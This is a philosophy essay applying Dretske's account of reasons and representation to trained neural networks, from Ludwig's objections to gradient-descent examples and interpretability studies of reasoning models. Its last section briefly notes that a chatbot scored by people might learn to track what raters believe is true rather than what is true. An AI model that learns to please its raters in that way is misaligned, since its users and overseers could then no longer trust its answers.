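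Lalor thinks Dretske and Allen both concede too much, because they treat behavior as something the inside of the head could produce by itself. A man who wants charcoal briquets finds them through the phone book and a dealer, so what he ends up with depends on his ties to the world as well as on his brain. This is harder to say of GPT-2, because the effects of its outputs in the world depend mostly on the people who read them, and a naturalistic theory cannot start from what readers understand.

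### Whether the meaning comes too late

Ludwig's main objection is that $C$ comes to represent $F$ too late for this to explain how $C$ came to cause $M$. On Dretske's account, $C$ represents $F$ only once its indicating $F$ has led it to cause $M$. The explanation is therefore that $C$ indicated $F$ earlier. In the simplified network, the weight from the rain feature to "coat" grew while the feature indicated rain but did not yet represent it.

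Training usually continues after the link has formed, but this doesn't solve the problem. Although the feature may represent rain by then, each further change to the weight still depends on whether the feature is active when "coat" comes next, so the changes would be the same even if the feature had no function.

Ludwig also argues that Dretske cannot fix this by adjusting his definition of representation. On the current definition, "$C$ represents $F$" means that $C$ came to cause some movement because it indicated $F$. Substituting this into "$C$ causes $M$ because $C$ represents $F$" gives "$C$ causes $M$ because $C$ causes some movement because it indicated $F$". The clause after the first "because" is then an explanation, when it should state a cause. Dretske could say instead that $C$ represents whatever it indicated in the past. Its content could then explain why $C$ causes $M$, but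 almost everything that has existed for a while would have content, including tree rings.

Dretske heard a version of this objection at a conference in 1991. According to Ludwig, he replied that representational properties explain behavior by pointing to the properties that cause it. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we wouldn't simply mention what the state used to indicate.

The reply is better than Ludwig allows. A sunburn is a burn that the sun caused, so its being a sunburn did not cause the burn. Still, "her skin is red because it is sunburnt" is a useful explanation, since it identifies the sun, rather than a hot stove, as the cause. In the same way, "the rat presses because $C$ represents the light" identifies which of the many things around the rat mattered in its training. But defending Dretske this way means giving up premise 4 as it stands. The structuring cause is the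 fact that $C$ indicated $F$, and saying that $C$ represents $F$ is a way of reporting this.

Even the weaker claim competes with a physical explanation, because training is a physical process. Ludwig points out that neurophysiology can supply structuring causes as well as triggering ones. An engineer could in principle record every change to a network's weights and use the record to explain the final weights without mentioning rain. So giving reasons a different thing to explain does not remove the competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* raises a similar doubt about attempts to pair mental causes with one property of an action and physical causes with another. The physical causes also determine the property assigned to the mental causes, so that property seems to have two causes.

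Ludwig's own example suggests an answer. The solidity of his desk explains why his computer doesn't sink through it, and so do the electrostatic forces at the surfaces. These explanations don't compete, because the forces account for the solidity. The statement that the feature indicated rain could be related in the same way to a long record of weight changes, by describing what thousands of separate changes had in common.

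### New behavior and new agents

The belief that you have insulted me may lead me to do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. Ludwig objects that Dretske's theory explains only the link that learning created. If $C$ was recruited to cause $M$ and later causes some other movement, its recruitment to cause $M$ doesn't explain the new movement. Dretske could reply that learning recruits $C$ for a role in which its effects depend on the animal's other states. But Ludwig doubts that reward could do this, since it only strengthens a link between a state and a movement.

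Gradient descent is less limited in this respect. It adjusts how features combine as well as what each does alone, so it can give a rain feature one effect in a weather report and another in a poem. Training can thus explain why a feature has an open-ended role, including its effect on a sentence nobody has written before. But Ludwig also asks how a process that responds only to nearby stimuli could fit a state's role to something further away. This worry still applies, because the loss in next-token prediction responds only to text.

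Ludwig also doubts that people who ask for reasons want to know about the past. If you were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what they did by citing their reasons. Someone who says she opened a window because she wanted fresh air has given a full answer without mentioning how she learned to open windows. Dretske has to say that neither the five-minute-old person nor the file that matches GPT-2's weights does anything for a reason. Many people will find this much harder to accept about the person than about the file.

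The disagreement may be partly about the word "cause". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues that Dretske uses it for two different notions, for which Dutch has separate words, *oorzaak* (cause) and *reden* (reason). Ludwig likewise distinguishes between explaining why an action occurred and showing what counted in its favor from the agent's point of view. A record of training might explain why a network produced an output without showing what counted in favor of that output from the network's point of view.

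### Meaning, information or mere co-occurrence

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring causes are not facts about meaning. They first argue that if facts about meaning were structuring causes, Dretske would have to divide meanings so finely that the result would be deeply counterintuitive. This problem could arise, for example, if two rats learned to respond to the same kind of light, one by pressing a lever and the other by turning around. If the meaning of each rat's state has to explain that rat's particular movement, the two states should differ in meaning, although both are about the light.

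Hofmann and Schulte argue that, even with such finely divided meanings, facts about information are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about representation. That $C$ indicated $F$ is part of what makes it true that $C$ represents $F$, but it is a separate fact that explains the link on its own. This agrees with Ludwig's conclusion.

They then argue that information is not the structuring cause either, because the structuring cause is co-instantiation, the fact that $C$ and $F$ occurred together. Dretske did not count coincidental co-instantiation as indication, but a rat would learn just as well if $C$ and the light had coincided by luck on every trial.

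The equation for the simplified network supports them. Its only terms are how active the feature was at each step, the probability the network gave to "coat", and whether "coat" came next. It has no term for whether the feature had to occur with rain or just happened to. If a run of coincidences had produced the same training texts, the final weight would be exactly the same.

A defender of Dretske can answer that such a run would be very unlikely. If a feature occurs with rain in thousands of texts, it probably depends on rain or on something connected with rain. Indication would then explain the co-occurrences, and these would explain the weight. Indication would be an earlier cause that a later one screens off, like the cold that closes the circuit. This gives indication a role in explaining the weight, but not representation, which still begins only once the link exists. Premise 4 is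 therefore false as stated. At most, what $C$ indicated explains its later effects, and we can convey this by saying what $C$ represents.

Rupert keeps more of Dretske's theory by applying it to the explanations of cognitive science rather than to everyday talk of beliefs and desires. On his view, a state becomes a mental representation when its relation to what it is about helps it to guide intelligent behavior, within a system that uses distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. He counts backpropagation, which engineers use to calculate how each weight in a network contributed to the error, as an example of such processing. His account can therefore accommodate mental representations in trained networks, but it doesn't by itself show that these networks act for reasons.

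### What the history predicts

A fixed network's training history adds nothing to what can be predicted from its weights, because the weights, the input and any random draws are enough to calculate every output. In practice, knowing the history can still save a lot of work, because nobody can tell how a large network will behave by looking at its millions of weights. If engineers trained an image network on photographs in which every cow stood on grass, anyone who knew this would expect it to have trouble with cows on beaches before testing it. But running the network on such photographs would reveal the same weakness.

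The training history is more useful than the weights for predicting what other networks will do. If the engineers train a second network on the same photographs from different random starting weights, its final weights will differ, so they can learn little about it directly from the first network's weights. But the shared history is a reason to expect both networks to have trouble on the beach. The history also bears on what would have happened if the engineers had used other photographs, which is the kind of question structuring causes are supposed to answer.

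These predictions all come from correlations in the training data. Adding that a state has the function of indicating cows does not improve them, but it does affect how we should judge the outputs. If the network labels an empty field "cow", a state with the function of indicating cows has failed to perform its function, whereas a state with the function of indicating grass has performed it. The weights and the output are the same in both cases.

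## Whether the learning must be the system's own

A thermostat turns on the heater because somebody wanted a warm house and believed the metal strip would respond to the cold. These reasons belong to the person who wired it, and the thermostat has none of its own. Even if training gives a network's states contents that help explain its outputs, the reasons for those outputs might likewise belong to the engineers.

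Dretske (1993) argued in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that intelligence cannot be artificial. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, says Dretske's reason was that genuine intelligence has to come from learning, and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks five years earlier in *Explaining Behavior*.

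### Dretske's case against artificial intelligence

Dretske asked whether machines have any intelligence at all, not how well they perform. A reader's notes on the paper, jzhao.xyz's *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, record two ways of thinking about intelligence. It can be like wealth, which only people with more money than average have, or like money, which everyone has, though some have more. A program that beats every human at chess might be intelligent in the first sense, but Dretske's question was about the second.

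Good performance doesn't answer that question. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping out the number with its hoof. Investigators tested Hans with and without blinders, a crowd and its usual handler, and found that it did well only when the person asking knew the answer. Hans got the answers right by picking up cues that people gave unintentionally, not by thinking about numbers.

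Dretske's argument seems to have four premises:

1. A system acts intelligently only if what its internal states represent explains what it does.
2. What the states represent can explain this only if they gained control of the system's outputs because of what they indicated.
3. In an artificial system, a designer gave the states that control.
4. The designer did so because of what the designer believed and wanted, not because of what the states indicated.

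It follows that no artificial system acts intelligently.

If an installer mistakenly believes that a metal strip responds to temperature, when it actually bends with humidity, the strip will still control the heater because of that belief. This case supports the last premise, which may seem wrong because an installer usually chooses a strip because it does indicate the temperature. Grzankowski's version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment has a similar structure. A box at a carnival gives sensible replies to questions written in Chinese. Inside, someone who knows no Chinese looks up the marks in tables and follows a flowchart. The replies make sense because whoever compiled the tables understood Chinese.

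Dennett's reply about evolution also applies to design. If natural selection can fit a state's effects to what the state is about, so can a competent engineer. Butlin considers the answer that thermostats would then count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. He calls this answer simple but unsatisfying, and suggests adding that an agent must be autonomous, meaning that it has some independence from what its designers knew. A robot that follows a programmed route through one maze has very little of this independence, however efficiently it moves.

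Dretske had another reason for keeping designers out of a theory of thought. In an essay quoted at length in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he compares such a theory to a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't list the attitudes of people who already think. Dretske concedes that you can make candy out of other candy, though you won't find out what candy is by doing so. The rule about thought is likewise a rule about how to explain it, and doesn't show that a designed system has none.

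Dretske also did not object to artifacts as such. According to the lecture notes, he thought that even a compass from a hardware store has a kind of aboutness that does not depend on an interpreter. But he did think that some things need the right origin. A $100 bill printed in your basement, for example, isn't genuine even if it fools everyone.

### States that arrive before their content

Dretske had assumed that a state's content can govern a system's behavior only if the system acquired the state by interacting with its surroundings. In *Comments on "Can intelligence be artificial?"*, published in the same journal issue, McNamara (1993) objected that a system's acquiring a state that represents something is different from a state's coming to represent something. An engineer could build a state into a machine at the factory, and the state could begin to represent something later.

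For example, an engineer might build a cleaning robot with an internal state $C$ that is active near the edge of a staircase. At first, $C$ has no effect on the wheels. After each fall, a learning rule strengthens the connection to the brake from whichever states were active just beforehand. After a few falls, $C$ stops the wheels. It gained this control because it was active before the falls, and it was active then because it indicated an edge. The engineer may have known in advance that this would happen, and the state was, in McNamara's word, "destined" for its content.

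Dretske's rat example supports McNamara. The rat already had a state that indicated the light before training gave that state control over the lever. If a rat can be born with such a state, it is hard to see why a robot can't have one built in at the factory.

McNamara's proposal still requires a history. The robot doesn't leave the factory with a reason to stop at stairs, and it will get one only if what $C$ indicates affects how the robot changes. McNamara calls the result a "tempered version of the classical dream in AI". Engineers could build a machine that would predictably develop a mind, though they could not simply write a mind into it.

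The robot also shows that something can be both artificial and learned. Someone designed all its parts, including the learning rule, but it learned to stop at stairs by falling. Dretske could reply that "artificial" applies only to abilities that a designer installs directly. The robot's stopping would then not be artificial, but his argument would no longer rule out all intelligent machines, only those whose designers installed the intelligence directly.

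### What engineers choose and what training determines

Butlin applies Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Researchers chose the photographs, the 1,000 categories and the method for changing the weights. As AlexNet learned, some pattern of activity came to depend on whether a photograph showed a panda. Training tended to preserve weights that led from this pattern to a high probability for the label "panda". AlexNet's developers did not need to know which pattern it was.

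Butlin concludes that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for acting on what its states represent, and regards this as a problem for the conditions because AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent. But it also shows that Dretske's argument against artificial intelligence fails for AlexNet, since no designer made the panda pattern control the output.

An engineer's mistaken belief has different effects in a thermostat and a trained network. An installer who wrongly believes that a thermostat's strip responds to temperature still gives that strip control of the heater. Developers may believe that their photographs will teach a network to recognize cows, but if every cow in them stands on grass, the network may rely on grass instead. Which of the network's states gains control depends on which were active when the label was "cow", not on what the developers believed it would learn.

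People's beliefs do affect the labels. If someone mistakes a bison for a cow and labels the photograph "cow", training will push the network towards the same mistake. But the label specifies only the output, and training determines which internal states produce it.

The developers' purposes matter even less to this. Two companies could train identical networks on the same labelled photographs, in the same order and with the same starting weights, one to count animals in a nature reserve and the other to win a competition. They would get the same weights, apart from small numerical differences between their computers. Their purposes explain why they trained a network, and perhaps why they picked those photographs. But to explain why a certain pattern leads to "panda" rather than "zebra", we have to say what the pattern depended on during training. Both explanations can be true, so the developers'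 reasons don't displace whatever reasons the network has.

An experimenter also chose the rat's light, lever and food, perhaps to test a theory of learning. Dretske still held that the rat presses the lever because of what its own internal state means. If learners had no reasons for their behavior whenever someone else chose their training conditions, no animal trained in a laboratory would have reasons for what it learned to do.

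A critic could answer that the experimenter used a hunger the rat already had, whereas engineers also supply the loss, and before they did so no output of the network counted as better than any other. But the rat didn't choose its hunger either. Butlin points out that every real capacity for learning comes from natural selection or design. If evolution can give the rat a standard of success without taking away its reasons, it is unclear why engineers couldn't do the same for a network. The engineers may still have failed to give the network anything like a desire.

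Engineers sometimes have closer control than this. A developer could find the weight that connects a rain feature to the token "coat" and set it by hand. Dretske's argument would then succeed, because the developer's beliefs about the feature would explain the connection. If the developer instead added thousands of sentences about raincoats to the training data, the developer's intention would explain why the sentences were there, but the connection would still depend on whether the feature was active when the network processed them.

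Even a system that does its own learning may depend on another system's history. Butlin imagines one system that learns a game by reinforcement learning and a second that learns from labelled examples to copy the first's moves. The first makes a move because similar moves led to higher scores, while the second, trained without scores, makes the same move because it matched the examples. For Butlin, the usefulness of the moves explains the second system's outputs only because its training data came from the first, so he counts only the first as an agent, even if the two play identically. The second system's states could still have learned contents, such as the position of a piece, since its own training connected those states to its moves.

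### Copies of trained weights

When training ends, developers save the weights in a file and load copies of it onto many computers. Anyone who runs GPT-2 today is using a copy that was never itself trained. If a state has to acquire its content through the system's own learning, it isn't obvious that this copy's states have any content.

Butlin's account is ambiguous about whether a system must have done the learning itself. Butlin holds that a reinforcement learning system remains an agent after engineers have permanently fixed its weights, because learning still explains its outputs. But Butlin also says that these claims concern particular implementations rather than algorithms. In one place, Butlin requires that the system itself "has undergone" the learning, which would exclude a newly loaded copy. Elsewhere, Butlin requires only that the outputs result from the right kind of process,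 a condition that a copy also meets.

Dretske's argument about the moth seems to apply to copies of a trained network. A new copy of GPT-2 gets its weights from a file, much as a moth gets its connections from its genes. The copy would continue "rain" with "coat" even if people had stopped writing about raincoats before anyone loaded it, just as a moth would hatch with the same connections even if the bats had died out.

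However, selection never rewired any moth, whereas training changed the connection between the rain feature and "coat" because of when the feature was active. Copying then preserved the change. Dretske's club of left-handers would resemble this case if the club had taught one member to write with the left hand and then duplicated that member. The lessons would then explain why each duplicate is left-handed.

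Reproduction doesn't copy the connections that training makes in an animal's brain, so a trained rat's pups have to learn about the lever for themselves. But this doesn't show that the connections would lose their content if something did copy them.

Copying a text preserves its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the meaning of a photocopied text is no mystery, because a human author wrote the original to say something. But a text owes its meaning to people who already think, so this shows only that meaning derived from thinkers can survive copying.

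Hearts are a better comparison, because a heart's function doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. On the historical view of functions, which Butlin adopts, your heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did, so it didn't need to go through that history itself. By the same reasoning, a feature in a copied network has the function that the original feature acquired in training, because the copy has the feature only as a result of that training. A file of random numbers that happened to match the weights would not have that history.

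Copying is also a normal part of training. Engineers often divide the work among many processors, each with its own copy of the weights, and combine the changes computed for each copy. If a machine fails, they reload the weights from a saved file and continue. Someone who denies content to deployed networks because they are copies would also have to deny it to many networks that are still in training.

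The copies can still make separate mistakes. Thousands may be running at once, each on a different text. If the rain feature has the function of indicating rain and becomes active in one copy when it hasn't rained, only that copy misrepresents the weather, just as one person's heart can fail while other people's hearts keep pumping.

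## Recruiting indicators that exist and building new ones

Dretske's learners, such as the rat, start with their indicators in place. Butlin's similar example is a bird that learns to eat only red pellets. Its visual system must already enter a certain state when red pellets are in view, so learning only has to connect that state to pecking.

A network with random starting weights has no state that indicates pandas. Gradient descent has to produce one, and it does so while giving that state control over the output. The simplified network with a single weight from a rain feature to "coat" doesn't show this, because its rain feature is already formed. Adding the weights that produce the feature shows both processes happening together.

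### Two layers of weights

Suppose the input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ after the token "rain" and $(0, 1)$ after the token "tea". An internal state has the activation $a$, and the output $y$ is how strongly the network predicts "coat":

$$a = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad y = v\,a.$$

The target $t$ is 1 if "coat" comes next and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is $d = t - y$. If the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$, its slopes are $\partial L/\partial v = -d\,a$ and $\partial L/\partial w = -d\,v\,x$. Gradient descent therefore gives

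$$\Delta v = \eta\,d\,a, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,d\,v\,x.$$

The change in $v$ alters how much the state influences the output, as recruitment does. The change in $w$, which I will call construction, alters which inputs activate the state. The factor $d\,v$ is the output error $d$ multiplied by $v$, the weight from the state to the output. LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* describes the general rule that a hidden unit's error is the sum of the weighted errors sent backwards from the output units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published this rule in 1986.

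Let the weights start at $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $v = 0.1$, with $\eta = 0.1$, and let "coat" follow "rain" in the training text. Then $x = (1, 0)$ and $t = 1$, so $a = 0.5$, $y = 0.05$ and $d = 0.95$. The updates are

$$\Delta v = 0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.0475,$$
$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.1 \times (1, 0) = (0.0095,\ 0).$$

The output for "rain" rises from 0.05 to about 0.075. The change in $v$ alone would have produced 94 percent of that rise, so the first step is nearly all recruitment. Construction's share increases as $v$ grows. If the same example is repeated, the change in $w_1$ is a fifth of the change in $v$ at the first update and about three quarters of it at the eleventh. The output settles at 1, with $v$ near 0.95 and $w_1$ near 1.06.

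If $v$ had been exactly 0, $w$ would not have changed. Gradient descent doesn't shape a state to respond to anything if the state has no influence on the output. So a state comes to indicate something partly because the network already uses it. In Dretske's account, the state indicates something first, and the learner comes to use it for that reason.

### How influence depends on covariation

While the weights are changing slowly, the growth of $v$ over many examples is proportional to the average of $d\,a$, which has two parts:

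$$\overline{d\,a} = \mathrm{Cov}(d, a) + \bar d\,\bar a.$$

The covariance between $a$ and the error is positive, and so helps $v$ grow, if the state tends to be more active when the output is too low. But the product of the averages can also make $v$ grow, regardless of what the state distinguishes. A state that is always equally active will gain influence if the output is too low on average.

This happens in the example once the training data includes "tea", which "coat" does not follow. With the starting weights, $a$ is 0.5 after either word, so the covariance is zero. Yet $v$ rises by 0.0475 for "rain" and falls by only 0.0025 for "tea". Most networks also add an adjustable number, called a bias, to the output for every input. Once the bias has removed the average error, only the covariance is left in the formula. Dretske's explanation needs the covariance because it is the only part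 of the formula that depends on the state differing between "rain" and "tea".

### Whether indicating can explain the role

If training on both words continues until the errors are gone, the state's activation is about 1.1 after "rain" and 0 after "tea", and $v$ is about 0.9. The state then indicates "rain" and promotes "coat". On Dretske's account, it got this role because it indicated "rain". But when $v$ first grew, the state didn't indicate "rain", because it was just as active after "tea".

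Ludwig objected that representation comes too late to explain a state's role, though he accepted that indication is present early enough. Here indication also comes too late. The same is true of AlexNet, whose panda patterns come to correlate with pandas only during training.

A defender of Dretske can point out that training consists of many small steps. After one update for each word, the activation is 0.5095 for "rain" and 0.4995 for "tea". This difference makes the covariance positive and accounts for about 1 percent of the next rise in $v$. By the eleventh round, the difference accounts for a third of the rise. The growing $v$ also speeds up the changes in $w$. Each round thus recruits whatever degree of indication the earlier rounds have built. Two equal starting weights are also a special case. Random weights usually make a state respond at least slightly more to some inputs than to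 others, so there is generally some indication to recruit from the start.

This reply has to give up Dretske's demand that an indicator make its condition certain, which already fit poorly with how animals learn. It also assumes that the state at the end of training is the same state as the one at the beginning. Litch, in *Identity Conditions for Indicator State Types*, points out that Dretske never says what makes them the same. They can't be the same because the brain is in exactly the same physical condition each time, since research on learning suggests that brains don't reliably repeat a physical state whenever the same external condition holds. Raw sensory signals do repeat, but only when the scene is the same down to the lighting and the viewing angle, which happens too rarely for learning by reward. And if the states belong together because they all indicate $F$, the theory is circular,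 because it was supposed to explain how a state identifiable without mentioning $F$ comes to mean $F$.

Litch asks for a purely internal description that also explains why the states have their effects. A single unit's position in a network is such a description. "The activation of unit 7 in layer 3" doesn't mention pandas, and the size of that activation helps determine how much $v$ changes. The unit doesn't have to repeat an exact value. In the two-layer network, any change that training makes for the input $(1, 0)$ also affects the response to $(0.9, 0)$. Position is less helpful for features that are directions in activation space, because training can rotate a direction, and someone then has to decide how far it can turn and still be the same feature.

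A different reply is that only the last stage of learning counts. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske held that a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of its learning period. On this view, a state that indicated nothing in particular at first can still represent "rain". But the last stage explains very little of the state's influence. In the run with "rain" alone, $v$ makes nine tenths of its total rise in the first twenty updates. By then the error is down to 0.14, and the updates shrink as the error does.

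The last stage may still explain why $v$ stays where it is. If the state stopped distinguishing "rain" from "tea", errors would return and training would change $v$ again. Engineers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight then keeps its size only because small remaining errors keep pushing it back up, so the state's present correlations sustain its influence. But the connection they sustain was formed in earlier steps, and Dretske wanted to explain why $C$ came to cause $M$.

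The more radical option is to revise the account, so that training selects the indicating and the use together. The output depends on the weights only through the products $vw_1$ and $vw_2$. Doubling $v$ and halving $w$ would leave every output, and so the loss, as it was. What training favors is a whole path from "rain" to "coat", and the state's sensitivity and its influence are two parts of that path. The second premise of the argument from training to content would then read: *training gives $C$ both its dependence on $F$ and its influence on the outputs, because outputs that depend on $F$ have smaller errors.*

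According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, some selection-based theories require only that a state's capacity to carry information emerge from a selective process. The paper argues that the training of language models qualifies. Dretske's earlier work was closer to this view. In his 1981 theory, the content of an internal structure was the information it was "developed to carry" during learning, which leaves room for learning to build the indicator as well as recruit it.

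Under this revision, what $C$ indicates no longer explains why $C$ has its influence, since both result from the fact that "coat" tended to follow "rain" in the training data. Someone who only wants to know where content comes from can easily accept this, but it would be a serious loss for Dretske, who wanted content to explain behavior.

The revised premise seems right about a training run as a whole, but the small-steps reply is partly right about what happens within the run. Once a state has begun to separate "rain" from "tea", that separation helps to explain why the state's influence keeps growing. So Dretske's explanation holds for part of a constructed state's history, and for a larger part if the state was a fairly good indicator early on.

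### Lazy training and feature learning

The amount of construction varies from network to network. Theorists describe two extremes. In lazy training, the features barely change from their initial state, while in feature learning they change substantially.

Lazy training is possible because a wide network can correct a large error with tiny changes to each of its many weights. Suppose the network has 10,000 internal states instead of one, each with an activation of about 0.5 after "rain". Half of them have an output weight of 0.1 and half have $-0.1$, so their effects cancel and the output starts at 0. To raise it to 1, each output weight needs to increase by only about 0.0002. The first incoming weight of each state moves by about 0.00004, which leaves the state's activation practically unchanged. The single state in the earlier example had to double its activation to reach the same output.

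How lazily a network trains depends on how its starting weights are scaled as well as on its width. Under one common scaling, training becomes lazier as the network gets wider, but under others the features keep changing at any width. Lazy training still changes the incoming weights slightly, and thousands of these tiny changes can add up to a noticeable change in the output even though each feature stays almost the same.

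Lazy training fits Dretske's order of events, because whatever a state indicates at the end, it indicated before training began. But hardly any single state is worth recruiting, since random weights are unlikely to produce one that responds to pandas in every pose and not to zebras. A lazy network recognizes pandas by combining thousands of features, each of which has a very small effect on the output and would be hard to describe as being about pandas. Feature learning can produce a state that depends on pandas and has a large effect on the label "panda", which makes it a much better candidate for content. However, feature learning constructs this state instead of recruiting an existing indicator, which doesn't fit Dretske's order of events. A network that starts from random weights therefore tends to have either the history Dretske requires or a state that is a good candidate for content,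 but not both.

### What reasoning models take from their base models

This dilemma does not arise for the rat because evolution and growth had already built its indicator of the light, a state of its visual system, before conditioning made use of it. Similarly, a language model already has features from pretraining when fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning may only need to connect them differently. If so, fine-tuning would be more like the rat's training than pretraining is.

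The best evidence on this comes from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers make them by fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model, called the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model drops one line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model was Llama-3.1-8B.

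They had the reasoning model work through 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the base model over the same texts, recorded its activations at layer 10 from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence, and subtracted the average over all the texts. This gave them a direction derived entirely from the base model's activations. When they added it to the reasoning model's activations, the model backtracked much more often, measured by how many of its words were "wait" or "hmm". Random noise and directions derived from other kinds of sentence had much weaker effects. Adding the same direction to the base model didn't make it backtrack at all.

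This case looks a lot like the rat's. The base model has a state that differs when the text is about to backtrack, but the state doesn't cause backtracking until after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also hardly changed the state. A direction that Ward and colleagues derived from the reasoning model's own activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one from the base model, while two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity near zero.

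The resemblance has limits. Ward and colleagues don't know what the direction indicates. It is active in many places, and they found that it and backtracking each sometimes occur without the other. They suspect that it is one of several signals that work together, and they examined only one reasoning model. Recruitment requires that the reasoning model responds to the direction and that fine-tuning gave the direction this influence *because* of what it indicated. Adding the direction to the activations shows only that the model responds to it, and repeating the experiment on more models wouldn't show why fine-tuning gave it that influence.

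*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares nine reasoning models with their base models. Four were trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation, which is supervised training on text written by a stronger reasoning model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained first on reasoning examples with supervision and then by reinforcement learning.

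For each reasoning model, they trained a very small sparse autoencoder on its average activations in each sentence, which sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then looked for a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, would make the base model continue as the reasoning model did. Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activations as one kind of sentence, and the hybrid adds the corresponding direction to the base model's activations.

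Their measure of success was the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}.$$

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, five of the nine pairs came out as follows, with accuracy in percent:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7% |
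| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

Across three sets of problems, the four models trained by reinforcement learning had an average recovery of about 76 percent, although the hybrid intervened on only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for distillation, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8 percent. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds, at most, for reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that distillation also teaches new ones.

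To test whether the directions themselves mattered, Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random ones of the same length in two of the reinforcement-trained pairs. The hybrids then did worse than the base models. Choosing the kind of sentence at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. Still, the hybrid needs the reasoning model to run alongside it and determine where to intervene, so some of the recovered accuracy comes from the reasoning model. The low figures for distillation could also mean that the search for directions failed, as they acknowledge. Nearly all of the evidence is from mathematics.

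For the pair that includes R1-Distill-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues studied, the hybrid recovered almost nothing on any of the three sets. This doesn't contradict their finding of reuse, because the two studies bear on different parts of Dretske's scheme. The direction that Ward and colleagues found is a candidate for Dretske's $C$, the internal state that sets off the behavior, and it was already in the base model. The base model lacked the response, so adding the direction had no effect there, and a hybrid that works by adding directions to the base model would fail too.

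The abilities that Venhoff and colleagues found in the base models correspond to $M$, like the rat's ability to press a lever before it had learned when to do so. The hybrid got its information about *when* to check a result or set a subgoal from the reasoning models after their training, so the 76 percent figure doesn't show that the base models already had internal states that indicate this. Reinforcement learning might have recruited existing indicators, or it might have built new ones and connected them to old abilities.

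A related result that Venhoff and colleagues cite comes closer to isolating the connection. In later work, Ward and other researchers restricted fine-tuning to what engineers call rank-one changes and still recovered between 73 and 90 percent of reasoning performance. A rank-one change to a layer has the form

$$\Delta W = \mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\,\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{b}.$$

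A rank-one update adds the direction $\mathbf{b}$ in proportion to how far the activations $\mathbf{h}$ lie along the direction $\mathbf{r}$. This closely resembles recruitment, since something already present in the activations gets a new effect. But fine-tuning makes such a change in many layers, and a change in an early layer alters the activations that later layers receive, so even this restricted training can build a new indicator.

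*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a more thorough change. It models a chain of reasoning as a series of switches between a limited number of internal regimes. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, it found more sharply differentiated patterns of switching after fine-tuning than in the base models, and it concludes that fine-tuning reorganizes the model's internal dynamics globally. But it measured how internal states follow one another, which could change a great deal while the features themselves stayed the same. Transplanting the fine-tuned dynamics into base models also improved their performance on hard problems, which suggests that the base models already had something suitable for those dynamics to act on.

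## Which condition a state comes to represent under reward

The rat got food when it pressed the lever with the light on, but nobody had shown it what to do. A network trained by reinforcement learning is in a similar position, because it gets a score for each output and has no right answer to copy. Several conditions may affect the score at once. If people score a chatbot's answers, for instance, the score may depend both on whether an answer is true and on whether they think it is. A theory that derives content from learning has to specify which of these conditions the chatbot's states come to represent.

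### How reward changes a weight

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning makes an output more likely in proportion to its reward. Engineers usually subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward so far, before they apply the rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{action}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\text{action})$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and the gradient shows how to change each weight to make that action more likely. The rule changes the weights in that direction if the reward was above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it was below. Engineers call this the policy-gradient rule, because a policy is a way of giving probabilities to possible actions.

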